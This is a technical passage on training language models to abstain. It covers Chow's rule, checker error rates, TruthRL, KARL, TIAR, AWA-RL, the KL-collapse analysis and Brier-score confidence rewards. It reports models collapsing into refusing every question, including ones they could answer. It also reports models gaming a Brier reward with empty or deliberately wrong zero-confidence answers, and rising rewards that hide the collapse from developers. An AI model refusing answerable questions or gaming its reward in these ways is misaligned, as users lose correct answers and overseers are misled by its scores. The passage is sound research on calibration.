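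Even with good estimates, a model may not learn the optimal rule. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) calls its results on gradient training a "dynamical caveat" to penalising errors.

### Answers with several claims

Chow's rule covers one decision with three outcomes, but the museum visitor asked three things at once. Kalai and colleagues suggest fitting long answers into the framework by counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, although they note that it would be natural to count degrees of error. With λ = 3 and the earlier chances of passing the checker, this all-or-nothing version gives the following scores:

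- hours alone: 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80
- hours and price: 0.76 − 3 × 0.24 = 0.04
- hours, price and access: 0.228 − 3 × 0.772 = −2.09

The penalty stops the model from inventing an answer about access, but the price is barely worth including even when judged alone, and the model scores far better by leaving it out. Comparing each part separately with the 0.75 threshold would avoid this, since 0.95 and 0.80 are above it and 0.30 is below.

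Errors also differ in size. Understating a ticket price by one euro does less harm than understating it by ten. Soen's general form of Chow's rule accounts for this by having the model abstain when its expected loss reaches the penalty for abstaining. Cheng and colleagues show that, for numerical answers scored by squared error, the model should abstain when the variance of the true value exceeds that penalty.

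### When a checker decides what is right

A faithfulness reward pays for claims that the checker accepts, so the threshold applies to the chance of acceptance. If the checker accepts a share a of the supported claims and a share f of the unsupported ones, a claim that has probability s of being supported passes with probability

s × a + (1 − s) × f

For an answering threshold of t, making the claim therefore pays only if

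s > (t − f) ÷ (a − f)

The checker that Pham and colleagues used had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, which is the average of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims. Checkers with the same average can differ in both accuracies. The table shows, for three hypothetical checkers with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, how likely a claim must be to have support in the passages before making it has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

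| Checker | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: accepts 95% of supported and 45% of unsupported claims | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Even: accepts 75% and 25% | 0.50 | 0.83 | never | never |
| Strict: accepts 55% and 5% | 0.90 | never | never | never |

With the lenient checker and λ = 1, a model does better by making a claim that is 85% likely to be unsupported than by abstaining. With the even checker and λ = 3, abstaining is at least as good as making a claim that is certain to be supported, because the checker wrongly rejects one supported claim in four. A developer who raises the penalty to stop a model from inventing claims could therefore end up with one that always abstains. Developers need to measure the checker's error rates separately for supported and unsupported claims before choosing λ.

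Even a perfect checker would test only whether the passages support a claim, not whether the claim is true. Suppose the passages clearly give a ticket price of €12, but there is a 30% chance that the page is out of date. A faithfulness reward favours stating the price whatever the value of λ, because the claim is certain to pass. A factuality reward with λ = 3 favours abstaining, because the 0.70 probability that the price is correct is below the threshold of 0.75.

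The assistant can avoid the conflict by changing the claim. "The website lists tickets at €12" is faithful and true even if the page is out of date, and the visitor can see where the figure comes from.

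## What happens when models are trained with a reward for abstaining?

Chow's rule gives the confidence threshold above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, but a model in training doesn't calculate this threshold. It samples several replies, and the update reinforces those that score above the rest of the group. Training this way has produced models that never abstain, models that always abstain, and models close to the intended balance, sometimes with identical reward values. Most of the experiments reward correct answers to short questions rather than agreement with supplied passages, but the update works the same way under a faithfulness reward.

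### Rewards for correctness alone

If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, GRPO never reinforces abstention. In a group that contains a correct answer, an abstention scores below the mean, so the update makes it less likely. In a group with no correct answers, all scores are equal, so the rewards produce no update.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness makes models less likely to refuse questions they can't answer. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with this reward on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of short factual questions. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B declined 6.0% of the test questions and Qwen2.5-7B declined 32.5%. After training, neither declined any. Llama's wrong answers still fell from 55.3% to 43.7%, because it learned to get more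 questions right. Qwen's rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, because it had more abstentions to turn into guesses.

If correctness-only training has stopped a model from abstaining, rewarding abstention later may not restore the behavior. In one run, Gao and colleagues followed correctness-only training with a stage that rewarded abstentions, and the abstention rate stayed at zero. The model no longer sampled any abstentions, so the update had none to reinforce.

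### TruthRL

The simplest remedy is to score a wrong answer below an abstention. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and tested them on CRAG, NQ and two multi-step question sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The training set has only 656 questions, according to *TIAR*, which reuses it.

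The table shows the percentages of questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, averaged over the four benchmarks. The correctness-only reward here is −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model and setting | Untrained | Correctness only | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with retrieved passages | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
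| Qwen, with retrieved passages | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Llama, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by well over half in every row, but its models also gave fewer right answers than models trained only for correctness. With passages, Llama gave 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, so about a fifth of the answers it withheld would have been right. That share is between 12% and 22% in all four rows, far below the threshold of one half.

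GRPO itself helps steer abstentions toward difficult questions. Wei and colleagues found that, during training, abstentions became more common in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups that also contained a correct answer. This happened even though the reward for abstaining was always 0, because GRPO compares each reward with the group mean, which reflects how difficult the question is for the model.

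They also tried payments of −0.5 and +0.5 with Llama on CRAG, with passages:

| Payment for abstaining | Answering threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. Their measure, right minus wrong, subtracts 1 point for each error, which favours the reward scheme with the same penalty. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the scores become −23.0, −1.6 and +3.1, and the +0.5 reward scores highest. Rewarding abstention moved the model in the intended direction, and the best value depends on how heavily errors are penalised.

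A more elaborate version gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. It did slightly worse, with the average score falling from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues blame the fixed labels, because the questions a model can answer change as it trains.

### The abstention trap

When Gao and colleagues used TruthRL's payoffs on NQ, the models became far more cautious. These are the percentages right, wrong and declined:

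| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Correctness only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

With 64 questions per batch, Llama soon abstained on everything. Every reply in a group then earned the same score, so all advantages were zero and learning stopped.

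Gao and colleagues trace this "abstention trap" to the first steps of training. Among the groups that affect the abstention rate, most contain only wrong answers and abstentions, because the model still fails many questions. In these groups, abstentions always get a positive advantage. For example, if a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 0, a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions has a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each abstention then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. A reward of −0.9 for abstaining would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. The update therefore pushes the model towards abstaining before it has learned which questions it could get right.

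Their remedy combines a group-dependent reward with a two-stage training schedule. If any sampled reply to a question is correct, correct answers earn +1 while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If no reply is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage, half of the questions use the correctness-only reward, which gives zero advantage to every reply in a group with no correct answers. The other half use the group-dependent reward, so the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward.

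The training schedule matters as much as the reward. With the group-dependent reward alone, Llama answered 36.0% of questions correctly and declined 50.0%, close to TruthRL's result. Without the second stage, it answered 50.6% correctly but 31.4% incorrectly.

On a reliability measure that Gao and colleagues adopt, KARL scored highest in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. The exception was Qwen on a set of multiple-choice questions, where TruthRL's reward scored 91.1 and KARL 89.4. When wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, Llama scored 26.0 on NQ with KARL and 23.4 with TruthRL's reward, while Qwen scored 2.1 and 6.8. KARL gave both models more right answers on NQ, but Qwen's wrong answers increased by more than its right ones. On the other three test sets, which differ from KARL's training data, this difference was higher with KARL for both models. On a set of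 biomedical questions, for example, Llama got 57.7% right and 9.5% wrong with KARL, compared with 39.0% and 4.0% with TruthRL's reward.

The group-dependent reward also makes the threshold for answering depend on how many other replies attempt an answer. In a group of eight where the other seven replies all attempt one, each with probability p of being right, abstaining earns +1 only if all seven fail, which has probability (1 − p)⁷. Answering earns +1 with probability p, so it is better when p > (1 − p)⁷, or when p is above about 0.20. With only one other attempt in the group, the threshold is 0.50, and if all the other replies are abstentions, abstaining is always better. The reward therefore encourages guessing when the model rarely abstains and more abstention when it already abstains often, which may be why the first stage is needed.

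### Payments that follow the model's ability

TIAR also bases the incentive for abstaining on the group's results. It adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempts in the group that were right. An earlier version added this term to the reward instead. That changed the group's mean and standard deviation, which weakened the signal for rare correct answers on hard questions, and accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. TIAR therefore adds the term after normalisation.

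In a group with one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, TruthRL's payoffs give each abstention an advantage of +0.71, and TIAR raises this to +1.37. With five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the advantages are −0.71 and −1.37. Both methods give abstentions an advantage of 0 when there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the threshold for abstaining stays at one half.

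TIAR improved only slightly on TruthRL's reward, beating it on 17 of 31 test sets after a single training run of 20 steps. Halving the bonus gave nearly the same results, but reducing it to 0.3 of full strength made both accuracy and abstention much worse. Nothing in the method explains this dip, so differences between runs may be larger than the effect of the bonus.

Because the bonus depends on failures in the same group, a model can get a larger reward for abstaining by failing more. Suppose six of eight replies abstain and two attempt an answer. Each abstention has an advantage of −1.58 if both attempts are right and +1.58 if both are wrong. KARL's reward works similarly, since one correct attempt changes the reward for every abstention in the group from +1 to −1. Ordinary GRPO doesn't reward deliberate failure, however, because each reply receives only its own advantage, so the wrong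 attempts still become less likely. Deliberate failure would be a greater danger if a developer pooled the rewards of the whole group or chose between models by their average reward.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, avoid this by estimating ability before the abstention training starts. Their method, AWA-RL, trains search agents, which can search Wikipedia several times before they answer. An earlier version of the agent, trained without a reward for abstaining, attempts each training question to give a success rate p. During AWA-RL, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention starts from

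1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage factor", lies between 0 and 1. (For the hardest questions, the formula uses 0.05 in place of a lower p.) Failing more during training doesn't raise this payment.

If the agent's ability stays at p, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p > 1 − p^γ. With γ = 1 the threshold is again one half, and a lower γ lowers it. The results below are averages over three benchmarks for agents that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples.

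| γ | Answering threshold | Right | Declined | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| 0.125 | 0.19 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 62.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |

The thresholds depend only on the starting payment. AWA-RL also adjusts the payment towards a target abstention rate, which is the average of 1 − p^γ over the batch. The payment falls when the agent abstains more than the target and rises when it abstains less. This prevents the agent from always or never abstaining, but it conflicts with Chow's rule. Suppose p is 0.9 for every question in a batch and γ is 1. The agent should answer them all, but the target is 10% abstentions. If it never abstains, the payment rises to 1, more than the 0.9 it would earn by answering. If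 it abstains too often, the payment can fall below 0, so that even a guess with no chance of being right earns more than abstaining.

A fixed reward for abstaining worked much worse for agents without the starting examples. With no reward for abstaining, such an agent learned to answer 49.3% of questions correctly. With a reward of just 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly, although Chow's rule for that reward is to abstain only when the chance of being correct is below 5%. Normalising rewards within each group probably explains this. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.95. An agent that rarely answers correctly at first would produce many such groups.

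### Payment size and supervised warm-up

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, and added "I don't know" as a fifth. The table shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

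| Payment | Answering threshold | Granite-2B | Qwen-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, the threshold equals the 25% chance of guessing one of four options correctly, so abstaining has no advantage even for a model with no knowledge. Above −0.5, the two models diverge. With a reward of 0, Qwen still answered most questions, but Granite abstained on nearly four in five. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but this gap is far too large to be noise.

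On a set of mathematics problems with open-ended answers, Granite had the opposite problem. It said "I don't know" to 0.03% of them before training and to none afterwards, because the update had almost no abstentions to learn from. Jha and colleagues therefore added a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning Granite on examples in which a random 30% of the answers read "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, Granite declined 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 50.4% before any training to 26%, and right answers fell from 49.6% to 35%.

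A warm-up that chose its examples more carefully did worse. It assigned the "I don't know" labels to questions that Granite had answered wrongly, and Granite was abstaining in about 60% of its replies before reinforcement learning began. On the mathematics problems, the final abstention rate rose from 12.4% with an abstention reward of −0.75 to 81.2% with a reward of −0.25. On MedMCQA, the same kind of warm-up kept the rate between 4% and 8% for every reward from −0.5 to +0.1. A reward that suits one dataset can therefore be far off for another, even with the same model and method.

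A warm-up can also protect against excessive refusal. KnowRL, which has an answering threshold of 2/3, starts with supervised examples, which its developers argue are needed to keep training stable. Amatya and colleagues tested this when they rebuilt the method. With the warm-up and a changed learning rate, their model refused 0.2% of questions near the end of 150 steps. Every run without the warm-up collapsed into refusals, as did every run at the learning rate in the released code. In AWA-RL's experiments with a fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining, agents declined 92.1% of questions without a warm-up and 23.9% with one.

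### How the reward and the KL penalty fade together

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) gives a common explanation for these collapses. It proves that a model trained with an error penalty can drift towards refusing everything, including questions it should answer, and that the KL penalty does little to stop it.

Let π be the probability that the model attempts an answer. Training adjusts π through a number v, where π = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v)), so a lower v means fewer answers. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns m = p − λ(1 − p) on average, and abstaining earns 0. With a KL penalty of strength β and a starting value v₀, each training step moves v in proportion to

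π(1 − π) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting version. The factor π(1 − π) multiplies both terms and approaches zero as the model stops answering.

In the museum example with λ = 3, a question about opening hours has p = 0.95 and m = +0.8, and a question about wheelchair access has p = 0.30 and m = −1.8. Suppose the model starts out answering 88% of the time and β is 0.04. Positive numbers push towards answering:

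| Probability of answering | Reward push, access | Reward push, hours | KL pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | −0.190 | +0.084 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.450 | +0.200 | +0.020 |
| 0.01 | −0.018 | +0.008 | +0.003 |
| 0.0001 | −0.00018 | +0.00008 | +0.00004 |

If each question had its own v, this would do no lasting harm. The model would learn to answer questions about the hours and decline those about access, as Chow's rule requires. But a network uses largely the same weights to decide whether to answer each question. If three in four questions are about access, the average update makes the model less likely to answer any question, including those about hours. By the time it has almost stopped answering, the updates that could teach it to answer questions about hours again have shrunk nearly to zero.

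The KL penalty does little to stop a model from always abstaining either. For a model that starts out answering 88% of the time, always abstaining has a KL divergence of ln(1 ÷ 0.12), or 2.12, which subtracts 0.085 points when β is 0.04. Answering at the original rate loses about 1.0 point per question on the same mix of questions. Che and colleagues show that a KL penalty computed in the opposite direction would keep the model answering some questions, because that penalty grows without limit as the answer rate approaches zero. A bonus for varied output, another common safeguard, weakens near zero, as the standard penalty does.

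During the collapse, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, and its distance from zero shrinks roughly as 1 ÷ t after t units of training. A developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement while the model stops answering.

The proof requires three conditions, and without any one of them the collapse disappears in the class of models it covers:

- Answering everything scores worse on average than abstaining. With an abstention worth 0, this means that average accuracy on the training questions is below λ ÷ (1 + λ).
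- The decisions on different questions depend on the same few parameters, through a confidence signal with a limited range.
- Abstaining is one of the actions that the model can choose during training.

The first condition also explains much of the sweep by Jha and colleagues. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering everything averages 2 × accuracy − 1. For Granite, with 46.8% accuracy, this is −0.06, and its abstentions rose sharply when the abstention reward went from −0.25 to 0. For Qwen, with 67.5% accuracy, it is +0.35, which is above every abstention reward they tried, and Qwen never collapsed. The mathematics results also fit. After the second kind of warm-up, Granite was right in about 27% of its attempts, so answering everything averaged about −0.47, and its abstentions rose steeply when the abstention reward was around that value. The same warm-up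 on MedMCQA is an exception, because Granite kept answering even when the reward for abstaining was slightly higher.

### A collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. The model's first token had to signal either an answer or a refusal, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. The model answered 80% of the training questions correctly only 15 to 35% of the time, and the other 20% correctly at least 90% of the time. The error penalty was 4.5, which gives a threshold of 0.82, so the model should have kept answering the easy questions.

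On 500 easy questions held back from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model could still produce the right answers, and did so 94 to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to reply.

A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same. The median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so the losses on hard questions had caused the abstention on easy ones in the main runs. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the KL penalty gradient was below 0.000000001. In the control run, the reward gradient was 108.

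In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version eventually recovered. This model was already cautious: when it had the option to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It still collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 the median rose to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so many easy questions were still affected. The theory predicts that such a recovery is possible but comes very late, and few developers would keep paying for thousands of training steps without visible improvement.

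The experiments used one model family and a mix of questions that Che and colleagues built to meet the first condition. The proof doesn't fully cover ordinary language models, in which answers and refusals share most of their weights, but the models tested were of this kind and still collapsed. Freely worded refusals, without a fixed first token, remain untested. The paper's proposed fix is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, and to leave decisions about abstaining until afterward.

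### Group normalisation erases the penalty

The runs in that test subtracted a group average but didn't divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does both, which creates a second problem when abstentions are common.

Take a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The scores are seven zeros and −λ, so the mean is −λ ÷ 8 and the standard deviation is λ√7 ÷ 8. The wrong answer's advantage is

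(−λ + λ ÷ 8) ÷ (λ√7 ÷ 8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

The penalty λ cancels, so the advantage is the same whether an error loses 1 point or 100. If the single answer is right, its advantage is +√7. The average advantage of answering is then √7 × (2p − 1), which is positive whenever p is above 1/2. A developer who sets λ to 9 intends the model to answer only when p is above 0.9. On a question with p = 0.6, answering loses 3 points on average under that penalty, but its average advantage is +0.53, so the update makes answering more likely.

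The penalty matters again when a group contains more answers. With λ = 9, one right answer, one wrong one and six abstentions, the advantages are +0.66 for the right answer, −2.63 for the wrong one and +0.33 for each abstention. The two answers' advantages sum to a negative number, so the group discourages answering, as the developer intended. For questions with p between 1/2 and the intended threshold, training therefore discourages answers when they are common and encourages them when they are rare. Che and colleagues show that the answer rate settles roughly in proportion to 1/G for groups of G replies, so the group size controls how often the model answers these questions.

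Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the effect of λ, but it doesn't prevent the collapse, which still occurred in the 1.5-billion-parameter runs. Replacing groups in which every reply abstained with newly sampled groups doesn't help either. The discarded groups contribute nothing to the update, so the model collapses after the same number of sampled replies.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

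TruthRL used GRPO with a reward for abstaining and still produced useful models. Che and colleagues think this is consistent with their analysis. TruthRL sets λ to 1, so its intended threshold is already 1/2 and normalisation doesn't change it. Collapse also requires that answering every training question loses points overall, and they think it plausible that curated data or retrieved passages prevent this. They add that a rising average reward isn't evidence against a collapse, because the reward also rises during one.

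The figures from Wei and colleagues support the point about passages. On CRAG with retrieval, the untrained Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones (48.8% to 43.5%), and correctness-only training raised its accuracy to 60.3%, so answering every question would have earned points overall. Gao and colleagues used the same payoffs on NQ, where Llama was right only 38.7% of the time, and saw a complete collapse in one setting.

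The results when models answer from memory, without passages, are harder to explain. Both of TruthRL's starting models were wrong more often than right on CRAG, yet after training Llama still attempted 55% of the questions and Qwen 34%. A negative average score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will end up abstaining on every question. An ordinary model may separate easy questions from hard ones better than the limited signal in the proof allows.

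Developers can check the first condition before training. If half of the museum's training questions are about opening hours and half are about wheelchair access, average accuracy is 0.625. Answering everything then earns an average of 0.25 per question with λ = 1 but loses 0.50 with λ = 3. With λ = 3, the museum would avoid the condition for collapse only if at least 70% of its training questions were about opening hours, which would leave fewer examples that teach the assistant to decline.

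## Is it better to train stated confidence and decide on abstention afterwards?

A developer can also leave abstention out of training. The model answers every question and states a confidence c, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right, and the reward depends on both the answer and c. Once the system is in use, ordinary software withholds the answer if c is below a threshold. Che and colleagues propose this method to fix the collapse they found when models could abstain during training.

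The approach suits products that need several thresholds. The museum's assistant, for example, needs a higher threshold for a wheelchair user than for a curious visitor, and one trained model can serve both. There is good evidence that such training makes stated confidence more accurate, but less evidence that it improves decisions about when to abstain.

### The Brier score

The threshold only works if the model has a reason to state its confidence honestly. A proper scoring rule provides one, because it gives the best average score when the stated probability is the one the model believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In the form that Che and colleagues use, it is

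1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected score is

1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals q. Suppose the museum's assistant assigns a probability of 0.80 to its ticket price being right. The table compares the Brier score with a simpler rule that subtracts the absolute difference between c and Y.

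| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score, 1 − (Y − c)² | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Expected score with 1 − \|Y − c\| | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The Brier score is highest when the assistant states 0.80, its true belief. The simpler rule would train the assistant to claim certainty, even though it looks just as reasonable.

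### Why the Brier score needs a correctness term

A model can also raise its Brier score by changing its answer. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states that confidence accurately, the expected score is 1 − q + q², which is lowest at q = 1/2. Below that point, the model scores higher by making the answer less likely to be right and lowering its stated confidence to match. For the access question, an attempt with a 0.30 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.79, while the false answer "The museum has no doors", stated with zero confidence, scores 1.

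The remedy is to add α points for a correct answer. The slope becomes α − 1 + 2q, which is positive for every q if α is above 1. These are the expected rewards when the stated confidence is accurate:

| Chance of being right | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone (α = 0) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| α = 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.90 |
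| α = 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.39 | 1.75 | 2.44 | 2.85 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that when the weight α is exactly 1, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state an accurate confidence. But for a given stated confidence c, a right answer earns α − 1 + 2c more than a wrong one. This difference is zero when α = 1 and c = 0, so a model that is always wrong and states zero confidence has no incentive to start getting answers right. Che and colleagues therefore require a weight above 1 and use 2 in their experiments.

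Training on the Brier score alone fails in practice. Damani and colleagues tried it on a model that had learned to answer 63% of questions correctly. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports the same failure, with accuracy falling from 31.2% to 0.6%. Rewards that included a correctness term instead raised accuracy to between 63% and 72%.

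The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is riskier because its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. With one point added for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores higher than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer every time, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse into invalid answers and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version.

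### One reward for every threshold

The combined reward is closely related to the error penalties that follow from Chow's rule, under which a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) for an answering threshold t. Multiplying the payoffs by 1 − t keeps the penalty bounded, so a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention still earns 0. Suppose the software answers whenever c is above t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer then earns c − c²/2 and a wrong one loses c²/2. Doubling these gives

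Y − (Y − c)²

which is the reward that Damani and colleagues use, and equals the α = 1 reward minus a constant. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at it through this kind of averaging. Training with it therefore prepares the model for every threshold at once instead of a single one. A developer who cares more about some thresholds can give them more weight, and the result is still a proper scoring rule as long as no threshold gets zero weight.

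### Results with stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), using 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model often had to answer from insufficient passages. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

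The table gives results on HotpotQA and average results over six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
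|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, probability of its answer text | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Same model, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Abstention earns 0.5 | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54.0% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
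| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy and almost eliminated the calibration error. A model could get most of that gain without telling easy questions from hard ones. If it were right 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be near zero and its mean squared error would be about 0.24. RLCR's squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for correctness-only training. But constant confidence would be useless for deciding when to abstain, since a threshold of 0.75 would withhold every answer. AUROC is therefore the more informative measure, and RLCR's 0.69 is a clear but modest improvement.

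On the other datasets, a calibration error of 0.21 is too large to set a precise abstention threshold. A user who asked for 80% accuracy might get much less. The gains also vary between models. With Qwen3-8B, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

The written analysis improved calibration, but the reward mattered more. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its output shrank from 249 to 113 tokens. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

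### Results with a threshold

The row for the abstention reward doesn't show which method abstains better, because Damani and colleagues told that model never to abstain during the test. Che and colleagues did apply a threshold to confidence. They used the same mixture of mostly hard questions on which the error penalty had made Qwen2.5-1.5B stop answering, but required an answer to every question. A small linear probe estimated confidence from the model's internal state after the prompt, and the software withheld answers with confidence below 0.82, the threshold used in the penalty runs.

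| Model | Answers above the threshold | Accuracy | Mean squared error of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, three runs | 47% → 78–81% | 43% → 69% | 0.27 → 0.22 |
| 7B, one run | 42% → 98% | 94% at the end | 0.05 at the end |

Coverage and accuracy rose together. A shorter set of 1.5B runs with a different optimiser improved less, reaching about 60% coverage and 57% accuracy, with no clear change in squared error. At the start, the probe withheld more than half of the 1.5B model's answers to questions it got right over 90% of the time. Che and colleagues conclude that the probe's reading of confidence, not the reward, limited results at this size.

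Training stated confidence avoids the collapse because the reward keeps correcting a confidence c that is too low. The push on c is proportional to 2(q − c). For opening hours, with q = 0.95, it is +1.70 when c is 0.10 and +1.88 when c is 0.01. When abstention is an action, the corresponding push shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering.

Deciding on abstention afterwards works only if the threshold stays out of training. In a simulation, Che and colleagues gave every confidence below the threshold the same score. The reward then gave no reason to prefer one confidence over another in that range, and the learned confidence settled at 0.7499, just below the threshold of 0.750. They also advise against dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, because doing so slightly distorts the scoring rule. Damani and colleagues had also left out that step.

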